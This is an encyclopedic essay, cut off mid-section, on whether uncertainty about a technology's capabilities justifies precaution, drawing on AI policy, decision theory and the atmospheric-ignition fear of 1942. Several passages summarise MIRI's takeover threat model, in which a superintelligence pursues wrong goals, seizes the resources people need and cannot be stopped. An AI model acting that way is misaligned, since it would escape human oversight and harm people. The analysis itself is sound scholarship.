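# Unbounded uncertainty about capabilities as a reason for precaution

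## The argument and what it claims

The no-known-ceiling argument is that a powerful new technology might cause a catastrophe, and that society should restrain it, because it is improving quickly and nobody knows how powerful it will become. The argument is most common today in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), but scientists and campaigners have reasoned in similar ways about nuclear weapons, particle colliders, genetic engineering and global warming. It is part of the wider problem in philosophy and public policy of how to act on a danger that nobody can yet confirm or measure.

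Spelled out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Nobody knows of an upper bound on the technology's capability.
2. The capability is improving fast.
3. A technology with enough of this capability could cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore this technology could cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore people should take precautions against it.

An upper bound is a limit that theory or observation has shown a quantity cannot exceed. The speed of light, for instance, is an upper bound on how fast a signal can travel. A precaution is any burdensome step that people take before anyone has established the harm. Precautions range in severity from funding a study to banning the technology, with monitoring, technical safeguards, limits on who may use it, gradual release and delay in between. The argument's conclusion does not specify how severe the precaution should be.

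Unlike the other premises, the premise about speed mainly supports acting early, if there is reason to act at all, because fast improvement leaves people less time to notice trouble and correct it. Speed is only weak evidence about where the improvement will end. Growth that follows the common S-shaped (logistic) curve is fastest halfway to its plateau, so rapid progress is compatible with a fairly close limit.

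### What advocates add

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, makes its case in *The Problem* (2025). The opening section is headed "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." In support, MIRI points out that computers have generally far surpassed people at the tasks they could automate, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It adds that engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal constrained the evolution of the human brain. These are reasons to think that human ability is not a limit for machines, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows of a limit.

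Before calling for a ban, MIRI also argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, would very likely pursue goals with great persistence, and that developers using anything like current methods would very likely give it the wrong ones. It would then take control of resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Together these steps form a mechanism, a chain of events by which the technology would cause the harm. Critics dispute several of the steps. But a critic who refutes only the five-line argument leaves most of MIRI's case unanswered, because MIRI and most other advocates of precaution make a stronger argument than that.

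Some readers who share much of MIRI's worry still thought the argument was missing steps. In the discussion under *The Problem* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that AI might stay near human level for several years before going far beyond it. The commenter estimated that three years near human level would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The lack of a ceiling at human level does not show how quickly AI would pass that level.

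### Three claims about limits

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating three different claims as one. C stands for the highest capability the technology can ever reach, and D for the level at which it could cause a catastrophe.

- "We know of no limit" is a statement about human knowledge. Nobody has established a figure that C must stay below.
- "There is no limit" is a statement about the technology. With enough effort and material, people could push the capability as high as they liked.
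- "The limit lies above the dangerous level" is a comparison. C is greater than D.

Whether the catastrophe can happen depends only on whether C exceeds D, and ignorance of a limit on C does not establish that it does. Someone who cannot see the bottom of a dark well knows of no limit to its depth, but cannot conclude that it is bottomless, or even that it is deep enough to drown in. If C truly had no limit, it would exceed D, provided that D exists, but the advocate does not need to show that much, because a technology with a well-understood limit is still dangerous if the limit is high enough.

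D, the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible, may also be unknown, or there may be no such level. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, and nobody has described a level of chess skill at which a program becomes a threat. The premise that "enough" capability could cause a catastrophe therefore needs at least an outline of a mechanism.

The word "could" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain whether it could poison her, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. Similarly, "this technology could cause a catastrophe" may mean that, for all anyone knows, it would, or that there really is a way for the technology to cause one. The premises of the bare argument support only the first meaning.

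By contrast, experts on the hydrogen bomb argued that a limit really was absent. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported on whether the country should make an all-out effort to build the bomb. The committee wrote that once designers had solved the problem of ignition, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" apart from the requirements of delivery, because builders could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and the energy released would grow in proportion. It expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to have some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing atomic bombs and to cause damage over hundreds of square miles. It saw no technical limit on the damage from a bomb delivered by ship.

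The committee based its advice on more than the weapon's lack of any limit. It estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A majority of six judged that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh" any military advantage, partly because the United States could already answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its stock of atomic ones. The majority also gave the absence of limits as a reason why the weapon's existence would threaten humanity, as did two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, in a separate opinion. But all of them were reasoning from a known property of a weapon designed to destroy.

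### From possible to probable enough

Suppose that the bare argument does establish that a catastrophe is possible. Two gaps remain between that and any given policy. One lies between "possible" and "probable enough to matter", and the other between "probable enough" and "this particular precaution is worth its cost". A little arithmetic brings out both. If the catastrophe would cost L, and a precaution costing c would cut its probability from p to q, then on an ordinary reckoning of costs and benefits the precaution is worth taking when

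(p − q) × L > c.

If a catastrophe would cause a billion dollars in losses and a precaution costs a million, the precaution is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who knows only that the catastrophe is possible knows at most that its probability is above zero. They don't know whether it is as high as 0.1%, or whether the precaution would reduce it enough.

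Analysts who can estimate p are dealing with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five common technical senses of the word. In many disciplines, the standard meaning is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. Decision theorists also speak of a "decision under risk" when the chooser knows the relevant probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on, or justify, probabilities for the outcomes that matter. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, extends the term to cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or which consequences count. Debates about technologies that do not yet exist usually fit this wider description. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a defensible value of p.

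MIRI warns that being unable to foresee what a superintelligence would do is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery ticket does not have a 50% chance of winning merely because it will either win or lose. For the same reason, "we cannot rule out a catastrophe" does not imply "a catastrophe is fairly likely". MIRI does think catastrophe is very likely, but it bases that view on its claims about goals and control.

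In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper about nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) called reasoning of this type the "mere possibility argument": A can lead to B, B should not happen, so A should not happen. The argument is not logically valid, because its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. An action might lead to something bad and still be acceptable. Adding the premise that people should avoid everything that might lead to something bad would make the argument valid but useless, since nobody could live by that premise.

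Validity is a poor test of practical reasoning, however, because many good reasons fail it. Hansson gives the example of a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. The visitor would be wise to listen, even though there is no evidence that it is loaded. Hansson compares this with a call to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument has the same form but is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, whereas the visitor gives up nothing of value by putting down the pistol. How probable a harm must be before it matters therefore depends on what people give up to avoid it, so the two gaps are not fully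 independent.

Hansson worries more generally that anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. Almost any action might provoke a social conflict that ends in war, and so might the decision not to act. He proposes two tests for identifying which of these arguments deserve attention.

One test is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let someone control other people's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's control of their limbs. The other test is to ask whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson answers that any useful new technology can be expected to produce such a divide, so it is not a special reason to oppose nanotechnology.

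*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) describes a later procedure, which adds a scientific evaluation of each argument and a judgement of its seriousness. One mark of seriousness is that the possible effects have no limit in space or time. Unboundedness therefore helps to rank the possibilities that remain after scrutiny, but it cannot replace the scrutiny.

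### From probable enough to a particular precaution

People who agree that the danger is probable enough to deserve a response may still disagree widely about which response, as current writing on AI shows. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued briefly on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that people will eventually build human-level AI, that progress will continue far beyond it, and that human existence will then depend on the machines' goals. He concluded that researchers should start work on the problem now. MIRI starts from a similar picture and wants a worldwide ban, with governments tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but holds that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers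 have limited resources. All three accept that catastrophe is possible, but they differ over how probable it is, what else needs doing, and what each measure would achieve.

Formal statements of precaution require these missing pieces. The precautionary principle is a family of rules about taking protective measures without scientific certainty. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and it forbids governments to use a lack of full certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". It therefore requires both a threat and a measure that is worth its cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also gives a more general formula from Alan Randall: if the evidence is stronger than E that an activity raises a threat more serious than T, people should invoke a remedy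 more potent than R. Someone who offers only the no-known-ceiling argument has said something about T but has not specified E or R.

Randall lets the settings depend on one another, so a remedy that is likely to produce new evidence, such as a monitoring programme, needs less evidence to justify it. This seems right, and it explains why the bare argument supports study better than prohibition. Daniel Steel, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, adds two conditions. The rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it because of the precaution's own dangers, and people should choose the least costly of the measures that pass this test.

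Steel's first condition matters because going without a technology can also be dangerous. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives the example of nuclear power. Opponents in the early 1990s cited the danger of accidents and the unknowable long-term hazards of nuclear waste. Given what scientists have since learned about climate change, the OECD asks whether the precautionary choice would still be to avoid nuclear power, or the opposite. It treats precaution as a matter of degree. For hydrogen fuel, it says that the existence of some unknown or poorly measured risks does not justify invoking the principle, and it recommends a stepwise, experimental approach.

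A precaution also has to work, which can make it far more demanding. MIRI concedes that a cautious AI project that halts on its own does nothing to stop incautious ones, so it asks for a worldwide ban. Similarly, the advisers of 1949 knew that American restraint would not bind the Soviet Union, but they thought it worthwhile anyway. President Truman disagreed, though not over whether the hydrogen bomb's power had a limit. In January 1950 he directed that work on the bomb continue, citing his responsibility as commander in chief in a statement reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014).

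### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish conclusions that are plainly false. *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) gives the example of a person who says that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. That person must also say that nobody can disbelieve in Bigfoot. Past technologies are the natural place to look for this fault in the no-known-ceiling argument, because people once feared them on similar grounds and we can now check what happened.

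Applying the label settles little without that checking. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) described giving up an exercise in which students looked for fallacies, because they labelled arguments without engaging with them, and most of the supposed fallacies turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. Old alarms need similar care. A warning may have been sensible even if no harm followed, just as pulling the trigger in the arms factory would not have been sensible even if the chamber had turned out to be empty. An old alarm bears on the no-known-ceiling argument only to the extent that the people who raised it were relying on a missing upper bound, and not on a specific mechanism that later calculation or experiment showed to be wrong.

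## How to choose when probabilities are missing

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world that the chooser cannot control. Suppose a government must either let a fast-improving technology proceed now or delay it for some years. The technology's capability may level off, keep growing while people stay in control of it, or keep growing until they lose control. The payoffs below are invented values in arbitrary units.

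| | Levels off | Grows, controlled | Grows, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 8 | 60 | −100 |

Delay postpones the benefits if the capability levels off or stays under control. If people lose control of it, delay makes the loss much smaller because they have had time to prepare. The argument that capability has no known ceiling gives a reason to include the two columns in which capability grows, but it doesn't provide probabilities for them.

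### Rules that use no probabilities

The maximin rule, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for proceeding and −100 for delaying, so maximin favours delay. To apply the rule, the government only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

Critics usually object that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. It would still favour delay if the value of proceeding under controlled growth were a million instead of 100, or if the chance of losing control were one in a billion. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a new drug for heart disease. Trials show that it is safe, and it will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term problem. A regulator who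 followed maximin would have to reject the drug. Maximin is also little help when every option leaves some chance of the same worst outcome, as with policies against a pandemic, or when both options risk catastrophe.

Maximin still has defenders for extreme cases. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, now endorses maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards against misuse. Farber considers the rule crude when precaution is very expensive.

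In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed a rule that also counts missed benefits. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Delay's regret is 2 if the capability levels off and 40 if it grows under control. Proceeding has no regret in those states, but its regret is 900 if people lose control. Since 40 is less than 900, this rule favours delay too. Unlike maximin, it would favour proceeding if the benefits were large enough. For example, if proceeding had a payoff of 1,100 under controlled growth, delay's largest regret would be 1,040, which is more than 900.

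Maximin and minimax regret can disagree about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would also harm land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is better under maximin. But the largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so treatment is better under minimax regret. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin.

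Adding an option can also reverse how minimax regret ranks the others, a stranger fault that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose someone suggests a crash programme paying 10 if capability levels off, 2,000 if growth stays controlled and −3,000 if people lose control. This raises the best payoff under controlled growth to 2,000, and the largest regrets become 1,900 for proceeding, 1,940 for delaying and 2,900 for the crash programme. The rule now favours proceeding, although the payoffs of proceeding and delaying are unchanged and the government would not choose the crash programme anyway.

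### Expected utility and the break-even point

Expected utility is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Daniel Bernoulli proposed choosing by it in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in axioms in the 1940s. Let p be the probability of losing control, and split the rest evenly between the other two states. The expected utilities are then:

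Proceed: 55(1 − p) − 1,000p

Delay: 34(1 − p) − 100p

Delaying and proceeding are equally good when 21(1 − p) = 900p, which means p is about 2.3%. Delaying is better if p is higher, and proceeding is better if p is lower.

By the same arithmetic, the absence of a ceiling on capability adds little to the case for delay. Let c be the chance that people lose control *if* capability keeps growing. Delay is better once c exceeds about 4.5% if continued growth is as likely as not, or about 4.3% if it is certain. Learning that there is no ceiling makes the danger more likely, but it also makes the large benefits of controlled growth more likely, and with these payoffs the two effects nearly cancel. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on c.

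Critics of expected utility object that nobody can defend a figure for p. Phillips-Robins replies, following the economist Milton Friedman, that people who decline to state probabilities still act as if they had them. Commuters may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they take the train. A policymaker must also choose, even if the choice is to do nothing, and so bets on one side or the other.

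This reply proves less than it seems to, because a government that lets the technology proceed is acting as if p were below 2.3% even if it has never thought about p. Its choice is therefore no evidence about the true figure. Jon Elster, a political theorist whom Phillips-Robins quotes, remarked that a political scientist could be pressed to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that we should improve poor estimates rather than turn to rules of thumb such as maximin, which suffer from the same human biases. That seems fair where better estimates are possible. Even where they are not, the break-even point is useful, because people who cannot agree on p may still agree on whether it is above 2%.

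Phillips-Robins also concedes that expected-utility calculations can mislead when a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates them, or when the harm has a fat tail. Phillips-Robins recommends that officials also argue in words for any policy based on such calculations.

Knowing the probabilities might not settle the choice either. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can agree about values and probabilities but differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. In her theory, a chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probability, which lowers the break-even point in the table from 2.3% to about 0.6%. Unlike under maximin, large enough benefits can still outweigh the risk. Opponents reply that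 the rule violates the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

Buchak adds that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She notes that differences in caution matter most for gambles that people take only once, because luck tends to even out over many gambles. Permitting a new technology that may escape control looks more like a single gamble.

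### Ranges of probability

A government that cannot defend one value of p may be able to defend a range, which amounts to a set of priors. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 20%. At 0.1%, the expected utility is about 54 for proceeding and about 34 for delaying. At 20%, it falls to −156 for proceeding and about 7 for delaying.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Both options meet that test here, so the government may choose either, and some philosophers find the rule too permissive for this reason. A stricter rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described it in 1982, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it axioms in 1989. It favours delay, whose lowest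 expected utility is 7, compared with −156 for the other option. Its weakness is that the choice depends only on the most pessimistic probability in the set.

A compromise associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results. For this set of priors, it favours proceeding only if the worst result gets less than about 11% of the weight. But the evidence doesn't determine the weight, which Farber describes as a balance between hopes and fears.

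Giving extra weight to bad possibilities because the odds are unknown can look irrational. Farber describes a classic experiment in which people could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that was half red and half blue, or from one with an unknown mixture of the two. Most preferred the known urn whichever colour they had to bet on, even though the unknown urn could not be less than half red and less than half blue at once. Farber thinks this attitude is more sensible outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation disagree completely, people probably do not understand it, and the truth may be something that neither model includes. The government's table may be missing a column, just as the urn may contain green balls that nobody mentioned.

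In this table, the most pessimistic probability for either option is the highest value of p. Under Γ-maximin, the government will therefore choose delay whenever its set includes a value above 2.3%, so the choice depends on which values belong in the set. Someone who reasons only from ignorance has no grounds for excluding any. But as Stewart (2025) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, if the set includes every probability from 0 to 100%, Γ-maximin gives the same answers as maximin. The heart drug would then fail again. To do better than maximin, the government needs evidence that excludes some probabilities.

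### Weak and strong precaution

Buchak distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle, in which lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to omit protective measures, from a strong form, in which it is a reason to take them. The Rio Declaration uses the weak form. The Wingspread Statement, drawn up in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

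The weak form excludes very little. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see the Rio wording as more than a truism, vague enough to fit every plausible decision rule. Every rule applied to the table so far can recommend delay without certainty. The strong form has more content, but Buchak lists three common criticisms of it: it lacks a justification, it is imprecise, and it directs attention to one kind of worst case although every policy carries some risk of harm.

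Much of the imprecision comes from the parts of the precautionary principle that its users must specify. The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) divided the principle into a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy, which match the T, E and R of Randall's later formula. In the table, the damage is a loss of 1,000 and the remedy is delay. An advocate who argues from the lack of a known upper limit on capabilities sets the evidence condition at "nobody can rule it out", the lowest possible standard. Manson objected that a principle with this standard defeats itself, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe from the remedy either.

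### Gardiner's conditions and the missing ceiling

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to say when it is reasonable to use maximin. He drew on John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia sets them out, Gardiner's conditions are:

- Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
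- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, meaning that the threats are credible.

A missing ceiling helps meet the condition about probabilities, since it is hard to estimate how likely a capability is to reach a level nobody has seen. The conditions about values depend on who is choosing. Delay guarantees at least −100, which must be tolerable, and gives up gains of 2 or 40. A comfortable society might care little about those gains, while patients waiting for a cure that the technology could bring might care a great deal.

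The absence of a ceiling on capabilities cannot meet the realism condition by itself. It removes one possible reason for thinking the harm impossible, but a credible threat needs some positive reason for thinking the harm could happen. David Resnik, another philosopher whose work the encyclopedia covers, suggests that a hypothesis is plausible if it fits with other knowledge, explains something, or has an analogy or a precedent, though it may still be very improbable. The record of computers overtaking people at one task after another is a precedent for continued growth in capability, but not for losing control. MIRI's claims about the goals of a superintelligence could provide a reason to consider loss of control realistic, if they are sound, and they do not depend on there being no ceiling.

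Phillips-Robins sees a deeper problem with conditions like Gardiner's. Officials need a threshold to decide which threats are plausible enough, and it will have to differ between cases. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new germ leaking from a laboratory is not. Setting these thresholds requires probabilities, and anyone who has them can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. This is a good objection to the claim that there are no probabilities at all. It has less force if the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.1% and 20%, because that range makes the threat credible without settling whether p is above or below 2.3%.

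Other critics doubt that any single rule can guide such choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, compares precaution to the varied practices navigators use to stay safe, and argues that these practices don't fit on one scale from weak to strong.

### Does the principle conflict with itself?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle, when stated exactly, is incompatible with other requirements that most people accept. He proved two theorems to support this claim.

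One theorem concerns a version of the principle under which people should prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe and be indifferent between options that are equally likely to. Peterson combined it with a requirement called covariance, under which making a bad outcome less likely makes an option better, other things being equal. Suppose two plans each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Plan A has a 9% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, while plan B has these chances reversed. The principle treats the plans as equally good, but covariance requires plan A, so nobody can follow both the principle and covariance. This is a real fault, but a defender can mend it fairly easily by dropping the indifference requirement and letting other considerations decide between options with equal chances of catastrophe. Stewart acknowledges that some defenders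 would do this.

Peterson's other theorem is harder to avoid because it concerns a much more modest version of the precautionary principle. This version says that if two options could each end in an equally bad catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and one chance is sufficiently greater than the other, people should choose the option with the smaller chance. That conflicts with an Archimedean condition, which says roughly that a better result if no catastrophe occurs can make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of one. Take a slow rollout of a technology with a 2% chance of catastrophe and otherwise mostly modest gains, and a fast one with a 3% chance and otherwise mostly huge gains. If the extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently greater", the principle forbids the fast rollout however huge the gains are. The Archimedean condition implies that in some such cases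 the gains are large enough to justify the extra risk.

Defenders of the principle replied that Peterson had excluded the cases for which people want it, because he assumed that people can compare all the options in value and any two events in likelihood. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that precaution matters most when outcomes are poorly defined and when values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Daniel Steel objected that any figure for how much extra chance of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit would be arbitrary.

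Stewart proves both theorems without those assumptions. He allows that some events may not be comparable in likelihood, and he assumes only that a person can pick out the acceptable options from any list, not that they can rank them all from best to worst. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because the person cannot compare them. Stewart also weakens the Archimedean condition so that it requires just one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The contradiction still follows, even though the condition no longer requires an exact offset.

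By this point the Archimedean condition is almost a plain denial of the principle, so the two unsurprisingly conflict. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who keeps the principle must refuse every trade of this kind, whatever the benefit. That would be difficult in practice. For example, people who build a dam above a town accept a greater chance of a deadly flood from a dam failure in return for water and power.

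Stewart's alternative form of caution applies the two rules for sets of priors in order. The chooser first keeps only the options that are best under at least one credible probability, then applies Γ-maximin to them. With a range from 0.1% to 20%, both options in the table pass the first step, and the second selects delay. If the range were 0.1% to 2%, only proceeding would pass the first step, and the fear of losing control would not affect the choice. Precaution decides only among options that have passed a test of costs and benefits, so a far-fetched worry cannot block something valuable. Paul Bartha and his coauthors prefer the reverse order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected utility. Stewart expects committed supporters of precaution to find that order more appealing.

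### The value of waiting

So far the table has treated the decision as one the government makes once, but often the government can decide again later, when it knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to decide later can be a reason to wait, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a wild area. A society that preserves a valley can still build there later, but one that builds cannot restore the valley if people come to value it more. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, which a planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will leave out. Henry called the bias this value creates in favour of preservation the irreversibility effect.

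The argument applies only if people cannot undo the step and would learn enough in time to change their minds. In the table's example, suppose that delay reduces the loss from 1,000 to 100 only if the government learns during the delay that it would lose control, and that the chance of learning this is k. If it learns nothing, it eventually goes ahead and loses the full 1,000. The break-even probability of losing control is then 21 / (21 + 900k). This is 2.3% when learning is certain, as before, about 4.5% when k is one half, and about 19% when k is one in ten. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, delay is never the better choice. An advocate of delay therefore has to say what people would find out in the meantime, and how.

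Under US federal guidance quoted by Farber, agencies facing large uncertainties should consider more research before they make a rule. The guidance also covers the benefits of further information, "especially for cases with irreversible or large upfront investments."

### When faster improvement favours slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology that improves quickly and may turn out to be harmful. In its model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to cause a "disaster" that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot then switch back.

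Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the worked example, this probability starts at 20%. That is about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the economists also wanted to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

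Write N and O for the current output of a sector under the new and old technologies. In the version where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [ O / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) ].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the permanent losses of a sector that cannot switch back, which are the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

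Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest and usually speeding up later. Surprisingly, when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, faster improvement (a higher g<sub>N</sub>) eventually makes slower adoption best. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to sectors that cannot escape it. And when future output is growing fast, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little.

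In their example, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Under their formula, about 29% of sectors would be using the technology by year 30 at the slower growth rate, and about 14% at the faster rate.

This is the best formal support for the idea that rapid improvement is itself a reason for caution, but the result depends on several assumptions:

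- Damage is large. If it is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement favours faster adoption.
- Damage rises in proportion to capability. A technology that became safer as it improved would not fit the model.
- Growth never stops. The model multiplies the yearly excess damage by 1 / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>), which is about 71 at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one, because the damage keeps growing for ever. A technology that levelled off would not produce such figures.
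- The technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. Delay therefore costs no progress, and the result concerns the *use* of a technology. It gives no direct support for a pause in developing one.

The assumption about endless growth matters most for the no-known-ceiling argument. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that growth has no limit, whereas the argument assumes only that nobody knows of one. They also supply the 20% probability of disaster as an input, so a reader who puts that probability near zero will get rapid adoption from the same equations. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values.

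They also use the model to argue for regulation. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so without regulation they would adopt the technology too quickly, and perhaps in the wrong order. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. Where that is impractical, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that society discovers harms only by using the technology, rather than just by letting time pass. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and also does damage of 5 if the technology is harmful. Without any learning, using it is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If one period of full use reveals the truth, people can withdraw the technology if it proves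 harmful, and they discount the next period by 10%, then use is worthwhile up to a probability of about 32%. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning should make an optimist adopt more slowly, while a pessimist may still have reason to try the technology on a limited scale.

The right model depends on the harm. Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which may appear only once AI is widely used and which governments can often reduce afterwards. If the danger is a permanent loss of control or some other kind of ruin, the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself, so people would need to learn about the danger from laboratory tests or small trials.

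## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air around it. The explosion would be hotter than anything people had produced before, and at high enough temperatures light nuclei fuse and release energy. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, whose nuclei are fairly light. If the bomb made some nitrogen fuse, and the energy from that made the surrounding nitrogen fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

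Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". At the new laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, Teller then gave the question to Emil Konopinski, who confirmed in much greater detail that the air would not burn.

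Teller feared the largest possible harm, but his fear rested on more than ignorance, because he could name the reaction and physicists could calculate how fast it would go. Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, argued more loosely in March 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water. He worried that the sea might ignite, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and wrote that nobody, however brilliant, could imagine all the possible results of going so far into the unknown. Physicists could check his worry about the sea in the same way as Teller's, but no calculation could settle his claim about the limits of imagination, which applies to every new technology.

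### The calculation

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the answer in August 1946 in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They asked whether air that had started to burn would gain energy faster than it lost it. If not, the reaction would die out however it began.

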